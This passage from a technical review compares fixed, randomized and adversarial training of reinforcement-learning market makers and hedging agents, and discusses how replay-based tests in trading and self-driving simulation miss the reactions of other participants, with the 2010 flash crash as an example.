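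The fixed market favours a market maker that trained in it, so Spooner and Savani also ran tests in random markets. Market makers trained in the fixed market kept the same average profit in these tests, but the variance of their profit rose by 98.1%, compared with 86.0% for those trained in random markets. Standard deviation rose by about 41% and 36% respectively, so random training gave only slight protection. Spooner and Savani report that adversarial training also did best in random and adversarial test markets, but they give no figures.

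### Why random drift made so little difference

The model itself explains most of these results. Leaving out a small term for orders that fill during the step, the expected profit in one step is

expected profit = earnings from fills + b × inventory × length of step

In random training, a drift of 5 is as likely as a drift of −5. The drift doesn't affect which quotes fill, and the market maker can't see the price, so its inventory is unrelated to the drift. Over many runs, the second part of the formula averages zero however much inventory the market maker holds. Random training rewards only the average, so a random drift gives the market maker no reason to hold less. Random values of A and k change the best distance slightly, but they don't penalize holding inventory either.

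An adversary that controls the drift can always make the second part negative by pushing the price down when the market maker holds units and up when the market maker has sold units it doesn't own. A market maker that held 10 units throughout a run would lose 50, most of the usual profit. The market maker therefore learns to keep its inventory close to zero, which a penalty on inventory achieves directly.

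Spooner and Savani also tried adversaries that controlled only one of the three values. Training against an adversary that controlled the drift produced a market maker with a Sharpe ratio of 9.51. Adversaries that controlled only A or only k led to ratios of 5.11 and 5.27, slightly worse than training with no adversary. Those adversaries made orders rarer, which lowers the profit but does not penalize holding inventory.

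Random training might work better if it gave bad draws more weight than good ones, for example by rewarding average performance over the worst tenth of markets. Letting the market maker see recent prices might also help. Halfway through a run, a drift of 5 has moved the price by 2.5, while noise has typically moved it by about 1.4. The market maker could then often tell which way the price was heading and adjust its quotes, as the robot arm adjusted after nudging the puck.

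### Repeating the comparison

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm in *Robust Market Making*, and this time random training helped a lot. The Sharpe ratio was 5.93 with fixed training, 14.79 with random training and 16.54 with adversarial training. Random training reduced the average profit from 66.8 to 61.0 but also reduced the standard deviation from 11.3 to 4.1.

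This is surprising, because a random drift should not change which policy earns the most on average. The improvement probably came from the way the algorithm learned. Wang and colleagues trained for 30,000 runs instead of a million, so chance variation in training may also have contributed. A standard deviation of 4.1 is also lower than random order arrivals alone should produce in this model. Their simulator probably handles fills differently, which would make their figures hard to compare with Spooner and Savani's.

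A small inventory penalty was again nearly as good. With fixed training, it raised the Sharpe ratio to 14.56, and adding random training raised it only to 14.70.

*ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2024) used a market in which orders arrived in clusters. Sharpe ratios fell to 0.67 for fixed, 0.79 for random and 1.04 for adversarial training. The researchers suggest that clustering may have made the market harder. But they had also reduced the normal arrival rate from 140 to 10, which would cut the best possible profit by a factor of 14 if nothing else changed.

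The ranking of the methods is at least consistent. Each of the three studies tried seven versions of the reward, with different inventory penalties or none. In the fixed test market, random training produced a higher Sharpe ratio than fixed training in all 21 comparisons, and adversarial training produced a higher one than random training in 20. But many of the differences were tiny, such as 7.07 against 7.06.

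Wang and colleagues also gave some market makers the option to stop quoting, which an operational design domain would sometimes require. In the 2023 study they almost never used it, and every version kept both quotes in the market at least 96% of the time. That would meet the London Stock Exchange's requirement that registered market makers quote for at least 90% of continuous trading during the mandatory period. But these agents saw only the time and their inventory, so they couldn't detect that the market had become dangerous. A developer can't rely on this kind of training to teach an agent when to stop quoting.

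None of these market makers trained across a range of volatilities. The 2024 study tested some of them at a volatility of 200 instead of 2 and reported stable performance, but the figures are hard to believe. At a volatility of 200, the price typically moves by about 200 over a run, so holding one unit of inventory would make the market maker's wealth vary by about as much. One of the agents finished with more than one unit on average, yet the standard deviation of its wealth was 3.29 at both volatilities. The wealth calculation apparently did not use the higher volatility.

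### Adding price impact

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, included both clustered orders and price impact. In their model, each fill raises the arrival rate, which then gradually returns to normal. At the strongest setting, a fill adds 40 to the rate, and about a fifth of the increase disappears in each step. After every trade, the price moves against the market maker, falling by up to 1 when the market maker buys a unit and rising by up to 1 when it sells one.

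They compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Who chose the market | Clustering and impact during training | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nobody | No | No |
| Random | Chance | Yes | No |
| Older adversary | An adversary | No | No |
| New method | An adversary | Yes | Yes |

The older adversary is based on Spooner and Savani's, but it chooses the market once per training episode instead of at every step. All four market makers received the last 40 values of their inventory and the time. Only the new method processed them with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information from one step to the next.

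Yang and Xu tested the results in 19 markets. Their main measure was CVaR 10%, which is the average profit over the worst tenth of runs. The following results come from one of the harshest markets, where the price rises, orders are scarce, and clustering and price impact are at their strongest:

| Training | Average profit | Sharpe ratio | CVaR 10% | Average final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
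| Fixed | 5.1 | 0.91 | −4.9 | −1.4 |
| Random | 9.2 | 1.53 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Older adversary | 13.2 | 2.56 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| New method | 20.1 | 3.66 | 10.7 | −0.2 |

The older adversary clearly beat random training in this market, but in only 9 of the 19 markets overall. The new method beat the older adversary in all 19 and random training in 18.

Clustering helped the market makers. In this model, a fill can raise the arrival rate above its normal level but nothing pushes it below, so clustering means more orders. All four market makers had a higher CVaR 10% in a market with only clustering added than in the plain fixed market. By contrast, price impact alone, at full strength, reduced the CVaR 10% of random training from 9.4 to 4.9 and that of the new method from 14.6 to 10.0.

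### Rising and falling markets

Whether the older adversary beat random training depended largely on the direction of the price. It won in all six markets with a rising price and lost in all five with a falling price. In the eight markets without drift, it won in the three that had price impact, although it had never trained with price impact, and lost in the other five.

Nothing in the model favours falling prices, so a good market maker should do equally well whether prices rise or fall. The next table compares two markets that differ only in the direction of the drift.

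| Training | CVaR 10%, rising price | CVaR 10%, falling price | Average final inventory, rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −1.6 | 9.0 | −1.3 |
| Random | 2.6 | 15.2 | −1.4 |
| Older adversary | 5.7 | 10.7 | −0.6 |
| New method | 15.2 | 14.2 | −0.2 |

The randomly trained market maker tended to end its runs with a negative inventory, which means it had sold units it didn't own and would gain if the price fell. Its average profit was 15.3 in the rising market and 27.3 in the falling one, and a constant inventory of −1.2 would account for the whole difference. The score of 9 out of 19 therefore depends partly on how many rising and falling markets Yang and Xu chose to include.

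The same tendency can explain why random training beat the new method in the falling market in the table, the only market where it did. Yang and Xu attribute this result to the market's lack of clustering and price impact, which makes memory less useful there. But the rising market also lacks both, and the new method won there by a wide margin.

### How much credit belongs to the adversary?

The new method differs from random training in two ways: it uses an adversary and a memory. Yang and Xu did not train a market maker with memory in random markets, so we can't tell from their results which of the two made the difference. Random training with memory might do well, since the best of Peng and colleagues' randomly trained robot policies had a memory.

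The comparison with the older adversary has a similar problem. The new method had memory, but it had also trained with clustering and price impact, which the market maker trained against the older adversary faced only in the tests. Yang and Xu attribute much of the improvement to memory. In their tests, the new method did better in all 25 combinations of clustering and impact, and some of the largest gains came with moderate clustering and no impact. That fits their explanation, but a comparison with an adversary that had the full set of parameters and no memory would have tested it better.

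A more basic problem is that none of Yang and Xu's four market makers had learned to trade well. Their simplest test market is the same as Spooner and Savani's fixed market, where Spooner and Savani's market makers earned 65 to 67 without an inventory penalty. Yang and Xu's earned 15 to 27. According to the arrival formula, such low profits would fit quotes about 2.0 to 2.6 from the price, at least three times the best distance.

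The likely reason is a lack of training. Yang and Xu used 800,000 steps, or 4,000 runs, compared with Spooner and Savani's million. They also grouped the runs into episodes of 50 and drew the market once per episode, so random training covered only about 80 markets. *SAiFE-gym* (2026), a set of simulated markets for the formula-based trading common on cryptocurrency exchanges, describes a trade-off in which drawing more markets for each policy update gives the agent more variety but less practice in each.

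The new method may therefore have led mainly because it learned faster. It was well ahead even in the simplest market, which has no clustering for a memory to track. Longer training could narrow or even reverse the gap.

Spooner and Savani checked whether their training had converged. They held each side's strategy fixed in turn and trained the other further, and neither side changed its behaviour. This suggests that the strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Yang and Xu found similar stability but argue that it isn't enough, because the market maker trained against the older adversary still did badly in some unfamiliar markets. At best, an equilibrium protects the market maker only from changes that the adversary can make.

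### A more detailed order book

The Avellaneda-Stoikov model leaves out the order book. In *Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play and Domain Randomisation for Robust Market Making*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Teurlings (2025) tested training across randomized markets in a simulator with an order book and software traders that use it. Liquidity, volatility and order flow could vary between runs. The thesis also covers opponents that learn.

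Teurlings used two popular learning algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the agent to keep trying varied actions. In six scenarios that were not used in training, randomization made PPO more stable and better at coping with new conditions. SAC found profitable strategies when it trained in a single market, but they worked less well in the new scenarios. Randomization made SAC quote more cautiously and perform worse.

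Wang and colleagues also used SAC for their main comparison, and random training improved the Sharpe ratio. The two results may be compatible, since their randomly trained market maker also earned less on average. Caution can raise the Sharpe ratio while lowering profit, so whether it looks like an improvement can depend on the measure. Tan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their four-legged robot.

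Teurlings recommends varying the randomization over the course of training, as Akkaya and colleagues did with their robot hand. None of the studies of the Avellaneda-Stoikov model tried it.

### Simulated tests only

All of these tests took place in simulation, so they show how a market maker copes when one simulated market replaces another, but they don't measure the sim-to-real gap. None of the studies tested its market makers in a real market, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their policy on a real robot arm.

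The random ranges may also be too narrow. Spooner and Savani describe them as appropriate but don't derive them from market data, and later studies of the model largely reuse them. For example, the parameter A never falls by more than a quarter, whereas in the large-seller scenario 80% of the other buy orders disappear within a minute.

Recorded data would be a natural next step, and other researchers already use it widely. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025), Zimmer and Costa reviewed work on market making and found that most of the studies relied on historical data. Spooner and Savani said in 2020 that they planned to apply adversarial training to data-driven models. Yang and Xu listed the same step as future work in September 2026.

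## Should the simulated market change while the agent is trading?

Static randomization draws the simulator's parameters once per run. Peng and colleagues could draw a robot arm's mass this way because it stays the same while the arm pushes a puck. But a share's volatility can double in an afternoon, and an agent trained with static randomization sees many different markets, none of which changes during a run. Dynamic randomization lets the parameters change during the run.

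Whether the simulated market changes during trading matters most for agents with memory, which did best in the robotics experiments. Most of the evidence comes from research on hedging, where researchers have also tested their agents on real prices.

### Hedging an option

Suppose a share costs 100 today, and a bank sells a straddle, an option that pays the difference between 100 and the share's price after 64 trading days. If the share ends at 108 or at 92, the bank pays 8. The bank receives a fixed fee for the option and wants its costs to be predictable, so it buys shares as the price rises and sells them as the price falls. Its gains on the shares offset much of what it owes.

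The right number of shares depends on volatility. Suppose the price has risen to 105 with 32 days left. According to the standard Black-Scholes formula, the bank should hold 0.83 shares per option if volatility is 10% a year, but only 0.39 if it is 30%, because a more volatile share is more likely to fall back below 100. An agent that sees only share prices has to estimate volatility from past price changes.

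### Why the uncertainty disappears

In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) explain how static randomization can mislead an agent with memory. Like the robot arm that nudges the puck first, the agent estimates the hidden parameter from what it observes. Because the parameter's value never changes during a training run, the agent learns to rely more on its estimate as the run goes on. In a real market, the value may have changed since the agent made the observations behind that estimate.

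Their simplest example is an investor who doesn't know a share's drift. The simulator draws the drift once from a bell curve with variance τ², and daily returns vary around it with variance σ². After n days, the remaining uncertainty about the drift is the posterior variance:

posterior variance = τ² × σ² / (σ² + n × τ²)

The uncertainty starts at τ² and shrinks towards zero. The returns don't appear in the formula, so it shrinks just as fast when they look nothing like those of a share with a constant drift.

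In the researchers' example, volatility is 15% and the investor's uncertainty about the drift starts at 20 percentage points a year, falling to 12 after one year and about 6 after five. They then tested what happens if the drift is +36% a year for five years and −16% for the next five. Their formulas imply that the investor's average estimate of the drift is 33% at the switch, 26% a year later and 10% at the end, so the investor would typically still be buying after five years of losses.

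An investor trained on a drift that wanders during each run gives old returns less weight. Its average estimate of the drift would turn negative about eight months after the switch. It invested less in the good years and earned less from them, but did much better over the whole ten years.

Volatility is easier to estimate than drift, so uncertainty about volatility disappears sooner. If volatility is constant, 64 daily price changes are enough to estimate it to within roughly 9% of its value.

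Taking away the agent's memory would not solve the problem. Mueller and colleagues point out that an agent without memory might fail to notice that volatility is high, and hedge too little when mistakes are most expensive. Preparing the agent for the worst fixed drift doesn't work well either, because if the drift could be positive or negative, the safest choice is never to invest.

### Redrawing the parameter

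Their solution is to redraw the parameter occasionally during the run:

- with probability 1 − α, the parameter keeps its current value for the next step
- with probability α, the simulator draws a new value from the same distribution as before

Static randomization is the special case α = 0. With α = 0.01, a 64-day run has a 53% chance of no redraw. Between redraws, the market behaves exactly as it did in the original simulator. But the agent can never be sure that old prices are still informative about the current value, so its uncertainty levels off instead of vanishing. Mueller and colleagues call this "stationary ambiguity". The uncertainty can rise and fall with market conditions, but it doesn't shrink just because the agent has traded for longer.

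The agent also needs to watch prices for a while before it starts trading. Otherwise, it would be unusually uncertain on the first day.

Redrawing too often causes a different problem. If volatility changes every day, calm and wild days average out within each run, so the agent rarely experiences a run that is wild throughout. In the researchers' tests, agents trained with a large α hedged relatively badly whether or not volatility shifted. Agents trained with a very small α behaved much like those trained with static randomization. A fairly wide range of values in between, including 0.01, worked well.

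### Similar averages, different failures

Mueller and colleagues compared the two kinds of randomization by training two agents to hedge a straddle. Both agents had memory and trained on the same distribution of volatilities, one with static randomization and the other with α = 0.01. Each agent observed prices for 64 days and then hedged for another 64.

The researchers tested both agents in both simulators. They then tried many pairs of volatilities, using one for the 64 days of watching and the other for the 64 days of hedging. The table shows a loss score as a percentage of the starting share price, so lower is better. The score weights worse outcomes more heavily, and the worst counts about 55 times as much as the best.

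| Test | Static training | Dynamic training | Advantage of dynamic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static simulator | 10.31 | 10.33 | −0.02 |
| Dynamic simulator | 10.19 | 10.15 | 0.04 |
| Pair of volatilities that most favours dynamic training | 16.42 | 14.94 | 1.48 |
| Pair of volatilities that most favours static training | 5.42 | 5.93 | −0.51 |

The first two rows show little difference between the agents, but the statically trained agent did much worse when volatility was low for the first 64 days and high for the next 64. Such jumps are rare even in the dynamic simulator, because about half of its runs have no redraw while the agent is hedging, and a new value is often close to the old one. If one run in 40 cost an extra 1.48, a plain average would rise by only 0.04.

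The test that exposed the weakness is a logical scenario with two parameters, volatility before trading and volatility during it. As with cut-ins, the developer has to choose the dangerous values deliberately, because random runs rarely contain them.

Dynamic training does worse than static training mainly when volatility stays low throughout. The largest difference in favour of static training is 0.51 and the largest in favour of dynamic training is 1.48, each about 9% of the corresponding loss. Dynamic training therefore saves more money in the markets where losses are largest.

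To check what the agents' memories contained, Mueller and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate volatility, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from each agent's internal state. When volatility jumped from 10% to 30%, the estimate from the dynamically trained agent rose quickly and became more uncertain for a time. The estimate from the other agent rose more slowly, and its uncertainty stayed fairly small even though the estimate was less accurate.

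The results were similar for an option on the worse performer of two shares whose volatilities and correlation were unknown. The average scores differed by at most 0.05. After a chosen shift, dynamic training reduced the loss from 4.77 to 3.79 in the best case but raised it from 0.81 to 1.16 in the worst.

### Ten years of share prices

The researchers then tested agents on the shares that made up the S&P 100 index of large US companies at the end of 2015. They used prices from 2006 to 2015 to choose the distribution of volatilities, and prices from 2016 to 2025 for the test. Each agent watched a share for 32 days and hedged for 128. The researchers used a separate pair of agents for each of ten types of option.

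On four simple option types, including the straddle, both agents performed about as well as standard formulas, and static training did slightly better. On the other six, which included options that become worthless if the share price ever crosses a certain level, dynamic training gave the lowest risk, often by a wide margin.

Mueller and colleagues also looked at the tenth of test periods in which volatility changed most. Dynamic training was again the best overall. The statically trained agents, which had learned to rely on old data, did worse on five of the ten options than the Black-Scholes formula with a simple volatility estimate that gives gradually less weight to older prices.

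These results support dynamic training, but less strongly than the simulated shifts do. Static training was slightly ahead on the straddle over the full ten years, even though the simulations had shown it to be clearly weak there. The test periods also overlap, and large US shares tend to become volatile together, so the data contain far fewer independent crises than the number of shares suggests.

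A firm could also retrain a statically trained agent every day on recent prices. Mueller and colleagues expect this to narrow the gap, but they didn't test it because it would take too much computation. Even a freshly trained agent would still act as if current volatility would last.

### Hedging with a second option

An agent can learn the wrong habits even in a simulator where volatility changes. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) describes an agent trained to hedge an option by trading the underlying share index and a second option with a later expiry. The second option gains value when volatility rises, so it protects the seller of the first option against changes in volatility as well as in price.

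The agent trained in the Heston model, in which volatility moves at random but tends to return to a normal level. For realism, the model's parameters came from fits to S&P 500 option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018, with the simulated runs divided equally among the 251 fits. The parameters stayed fixed during a run, while volatility moved. The agent saw current option prices, which reflect the volatility traders expect, so it had less need to work out volatility from past share prices.

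The researchers then tested the agent on S&P 500 options from January 2019 to July 2022, without further training. They compared it with two standard methods, one that trades only the index and one that also trades the second option. The table shows the standard deviation of total profit as a percentage of the starting index level, where a lower value means a better hedge.

| Test data | Index only | Index and second option | Trained agent |
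|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.286 | 0.582 | 0.481 |
| Real, all years | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 |
| 2019 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| 2020 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 |
| 2022 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 |

Over the whole period, the agent's result on real prices was almost the same as in simulation, which looks like a very small sim-to-real gap. The yearly results are less reassuring because the agent had the steadiest profits in 2019 and 2020, but the standard method with two instruments was steadier in 2021 and 2022.

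The agent's holdings help explain this. For each option it had sold, it held an average of 0.77 units of the second option on real data and 0.76 in simulation, compared with 0.70 for the standard method in both. In the Heston model, a jump in volatility is partly temporary, so it affects an option that expires soon more than one that expires later, and an agent needs more of the later option to offset it. The agent learned to hold more in simulation and did the same on real data, whether or not that suited the real market.

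The extra holdings gain when volatility rises, as it did in the pandemic crash of 2020, so the agent may have succeeded partly because its habit happened to suit that year. Colombi and colleagues warn that an agent is likely to share the shortcomings of the model it trained on. Their data also contain only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days. The 1,193 test runs within those periods share the same index movements, so they provide much less evidence than 1,193 independent runs would.

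### Training against altered prices

An adversary can also prepare a hedging agent for unfamiliar markets. In the market-making studies, the adversary chose parameters such as the drift. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025), it alters the simulated price paths directly. It calculates which small changes to each path would increase the agent's loss the most, within a limit on the total change across all paths. The agent then trains on both the original and the altered paths.

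Adversarial training helped most when data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, it cut the average loss on new simulated paths from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, ordinary training did almost as well. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from keeping the agent from overfitting a small data set.

He and colleagues also tested hedges for five large US companies on real prices from 9 March 2020, early in the pandemic crash. Fixed training used one set of estimated parameters for each company, while random training drew the parameters from intervals that covered 26 estimates made between 2008 and 2020. The table shows the profit or loss, with every share price scaled to start at 10.

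| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 |
| Random | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 |
| Fixed, with adversary | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 |
| Random, with adversary | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 |

Without an adversary, random parameters improved the result for all five companies. With an adversary, they improved it for Google and Microsoft but made it worse for the other three. Perhaps the agent was already preparing for altered prices, and the wide intervals made it prepare for too much. The random training follows an earlier method. Mueller and colleagues say this method redraws the parameters independently at each step and can make a hedge too cautious.

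Five price paths are too few to show whether a hedge makes costs predictable. Each figure in the table comes from a single path, and a poor hedge can make money on one path by luck. To find out, He and colleagues would need many paths for each company.

In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) extended the method to markets that change between hedging periods. Their adversary can alter the price paths and give more weight to the most harmful ones. They also weighted recent training data more heavily than old data.

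One test used a simulated market whose drift and long-run volatility changed steadily over time, and measured the average loss in the worst outcomes on data well beyond the training period. The adversary reduced this loss from 8.99 to 7.27. Giving recent data more weight reduced it only to 8.71 alone, and to 7.22 when combined with the adversary. Adapting to recent conditions therefore helped much less than preparing for conditions that the data didn't contain.

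The gains were less consistent when the researchers based the simulations on the same five companies. They fitted one model to prices from 2008 to 2019 for training and another to prices from 2024 and 2025 for testing. Across ten comparisons, covering fixed and random training for each company, the adversary reduced the risk in six, made no difference in three and increased it in one. Schneider and colleagues describe the gains as "stock dependent". Prices fell less severely in the test period than in the training period, so precautions learned from the adversary had less chance to help. The test paths were simulated, so this is weaker evidence about real markets than a test on recorded prices.

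### Prices that ignore the agent

All four studies assume that the agent's trades don't move prices. Mueller and colleagues state this explicitly and limit their method to such problems. They note that a robot in a new room should be able to reduce its uncertainty by exploring, whereas their hedging agent can't learn about the market through its choice of trades. A market maker is in between, because it has to post quotes at a given distance to learn how often they fill.

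The assumption is reasonable for a bank that hedges one small option on a heavily traded share. It is much less reasonable if many banks have sold the same straddle, because they will all buy as the price rises and sell as it falls. Their trades would make the price swings larger, which none of these tests would show.

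## What happens to a test when the agent's own orders move the market?

Any test on recorded data assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way if the agent had been there. Developers of self-driving cars make this assumption when they replay recorded traffic, and they have measured how much it distorts their results.

### Recorded traffic that ignores the car

Suppose a recording shows a human driver staying in the left lane while a van moves into the right one. If a simulated car replaces the human and chooses the right lane, the recorded van drives into it, although a real van driver would probably have waited.

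*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used benchmark for planners (the software that chooses a car's path), describes three kinds of test:

- In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path but doesn't control the car. The test compares its proposal with what the human driver did.
- In a non-reactive closed-loop test, the planner controls the car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.
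- In a reactive closed-loop test, other vehicles respond to the car.

A replay test of a trading agent resembles a non-reactive closed-loop driving test, in which other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on open-loop, non-reactive closed-loop and reactive closed-loop tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

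| Planner | Open-loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open received only the route and the car's own motion, yet it predicted the human driver's path well without any information about other traffic. When it had to control the car, its small errors accumulated and it could drift off the road. Learned planners have since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a purely learned planner scored 93.87 in non-reactive traffic and 93.12 in reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. Prediction error is still a poor measure of driving quality, although *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that it is still the most common one.

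The human driver's score fell from 94 to 80 when the traffic became reactive, more because of how the simulated cars drove than how the human did. Those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with cars trained on recorded traffic, and the human's score on its main test set rose from 76 to 94.

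The new traffic also changed which planner scored higher. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75 to 67, while a learned planner rose from 69 to 76. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) had already warned that a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model might have an unfair advantage in traffic that follows a similar model. A trading firm could give its agent the same kind of advantage by testing it against simulated traders built on the agent's own assumptions.

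Replay can also make a planner look responsible for crashes it didn't cause. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners in reconstructed street scenes. With recorded traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, and most of these collisions were not the planner's fault. Reactive traffic removed nearly all of those. Replay also undercounted the collisions that the planners did cause, perhaps because many runs ended before the planner had time to make a mistake.

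### How developers judge reactive traffic

Simulators such as *Waymax* (2023) start from a recorded scene and let the tester choose how the other road users then behave. The tester has to decide whether that behaviour is realistic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) argues that recorded cars look too aggressive because they never give way, while simple rule-based cars are too accommodating.

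Entrants to their challenge simulate the next eight seconds of a recorded scene 32 times. An entry's score depends on how likely the real outcome was according to its simulations, using nine measurements such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. For example, if a real car was travelling at about 10 m/s and did the same in a quarter of the simulations, speed scores about 0.25. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645 overall, while a copy of the recording itself scored 0.722.

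A high score in Waymo's challenge does not show that the traffic would react well to an unfamiliar planner, because the entrant's software also moves the car that a planner would normally control and can steer everyone away from a collision. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took control of that car away from the traffic model. In 2,636 chosen scenes, they made the car depart from the recording, for example by turning another way or slowing down, so that the others had to respond. Recorded traffic hit the car in 83% of these scenes. They also counted how often simulated traffic caused collisions, left the road or moved in physically impossible ways, and found that more realistic traffic does not necessarily react better.

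Even this benchmark can't compare the simulated reactions with real ones, because nobody recorded what the other drivers would have done. *ReactDrive* (2026) instead asked people which of two simulated reactions looked more plausible, but few people could make that judgment about an order book.

### The square-root rule

Replaying recorded market data tends to make a trading agent look better than it is, because the recorded traders don't react to its orders. A recorded buyer doesn't lower its price after the agent has sold to someone else, so the agent can keep selling at prices that its own sales would have pushed down. In driving tests, replay tends to make the car look worse than it is, since recorded drivers never brake for it.

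Market impact is the price change that an agent's own orders cause. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) divides it into a temporary part that vanishes quickly, a transient part that fades gradually and a permanent part that remains. A replay test can include only the temporary part, because the price has to return to its recorded value.

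Traders often estimate the impact of a large order with the square-root rule:

impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Y is a constant that traders estimate from data, usually around 1. If the volatility is 2% a day and the order is 1% of the day's volume, the impact with Y = 1 is 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. The next table applies the rule to the example share, which has a daily volume of 5 million.

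| Amount sold | Share of daily volume | Predicted impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares, one of the agent's orders | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 shares, the agent's largest position | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| 50,000 shares | 1% | 0.2% |
| 200,000 shares, the large seller's order | 4% | 0.4% |

An impact of 0.2% is large compared with what a market maker earns on each share. The four US shares that Noble and colleagues studied cost about $30 each and usually have a spread of one cent, or 0.033% of the price, which is one-sixth of that impact.

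A large sale pushes the price down as it proceeds, so the earlier shares sell for more than the later ones. If the impact grows with the square root of the amount sold so far, the average impact per share is two-thirds of the final impact. An agent that sells 10,000 shares therefore loses about 0.06% per share on average, nearly twice the spread.

Under the square-root rule, an order one hundredth the size still has a tenth of the impact. Spooner and Savani assumed that their agent's orders were too small to move the market, which is more plausible for its quotes than for its market orders. But the rule describes large orders that traders split into pieces, so it gives only a rough idea of the impact of a single order for 1,000 shares.

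The rule also describes fairly normal markets. It predicts that the large seller's orders would lower the price by 0.4%, but the price in that scenario fell by 3% because most of the other buyers had left. A developer who used the rule to simulate a crisis would make the crisis far too mild.

### A sale that sped itself up

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report, published that September by the SEC and the US futures regulator, describes a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company set its software to target sales of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

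High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading counted as volume, so the software sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10,000 contracts a minute would trade without the program, and that other traders resell each contract it sells m times within a minute. In each minute, the program sells

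sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + m) × sales in the previous minute)

If nobody resells the contracts, sales settle at 989 a minute. If traders resell each one five times, sales settle at 1,957 a minute. If they resell each one eleven times, sales keep growing, because each extra contract sold in one minute leads to 0.09 × 12, or 1.08, extra contracts in the next.

A replay test would have missed this loop. With recorded volume, the program's sales could not have raised the volume that controlled its speed, so m would in effect have been −1 and sales would have stayed at 900 a minute. Replaying 6 May itself would not help either. If the developer changed the program so that it stopped selling when the price fell too far, the recorded price would still crash, as if the original program were still running.

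How much the program contributed to the crash is disputed. CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, denied that the sale had caused it. According to the official report, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time the exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45, and it then sold the remaining 40,000 while prices were recovering. But a rule that ties sales to volume is risky even if it played a smaller part that day, and a developer could have found the problem with a simulator in which other traders resell what they buy.

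### An order book that remembers trades

Noble and colleagues built their simulator from two years of order-book data on the four US shares. At each step, it checks the spread and whether the waiting buy orders or the waiting sell orders add up to more shares. It then draws the next event at random, based on how often each kind of event followed similar conditions in the data.

This basic version had no memory of past trades. In simulated large orders, the impact grew in proportion to the amount traded and did not fade afterwards. The researchers therefore added a running total of recent buying and selling:

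pressure = sum over past trades of (direction × √size × weight)

weight = (1 + seconds since the trade / 50)^(−3/2)

The direction is +1 for a buy and −1 for a sell, and one unit of size is a typical order. A buy of four units adds 2 to the pressure at first, and this contribution falls to 0.7 after 50 seconds and 0.04 after ten minutes. When the pressure is positive, the simulator multiplies the relative chance of a sale by e^(0.036 × pressure). Ten such buys in quick succession raise the pressure to 20 and roughly double that relative chance.

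Someone who keeps buying meets more and more sellers, so the price rises more slowly. When the buying stops, the extra sellers remain for a while and push the price part of the way back. The average price followed this pattern across 500,000 simulated large orders.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the figure of 0.036 to make the simulated orders follow a theoretical curve. On that curve, 41% of the peak impact remains ten minutes after a ten-minute order ends. They did not check the curve against real large orders. Doing so would have required private data from a broker or trading firm.

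In other comparisons with real data, the simulator came close on the mix of events, average volatility and ordinary five-minute price changes. Large price changes were too rare, and trading activity varied too little because the simulator has no quiet or busy regimes. A developer who wants to test an agent in a crisis would therefore have to add the crisis. The memory could even make this harder, because it makes heavy selling attract buyers, whereas in the flash crash, selling led to more selling.

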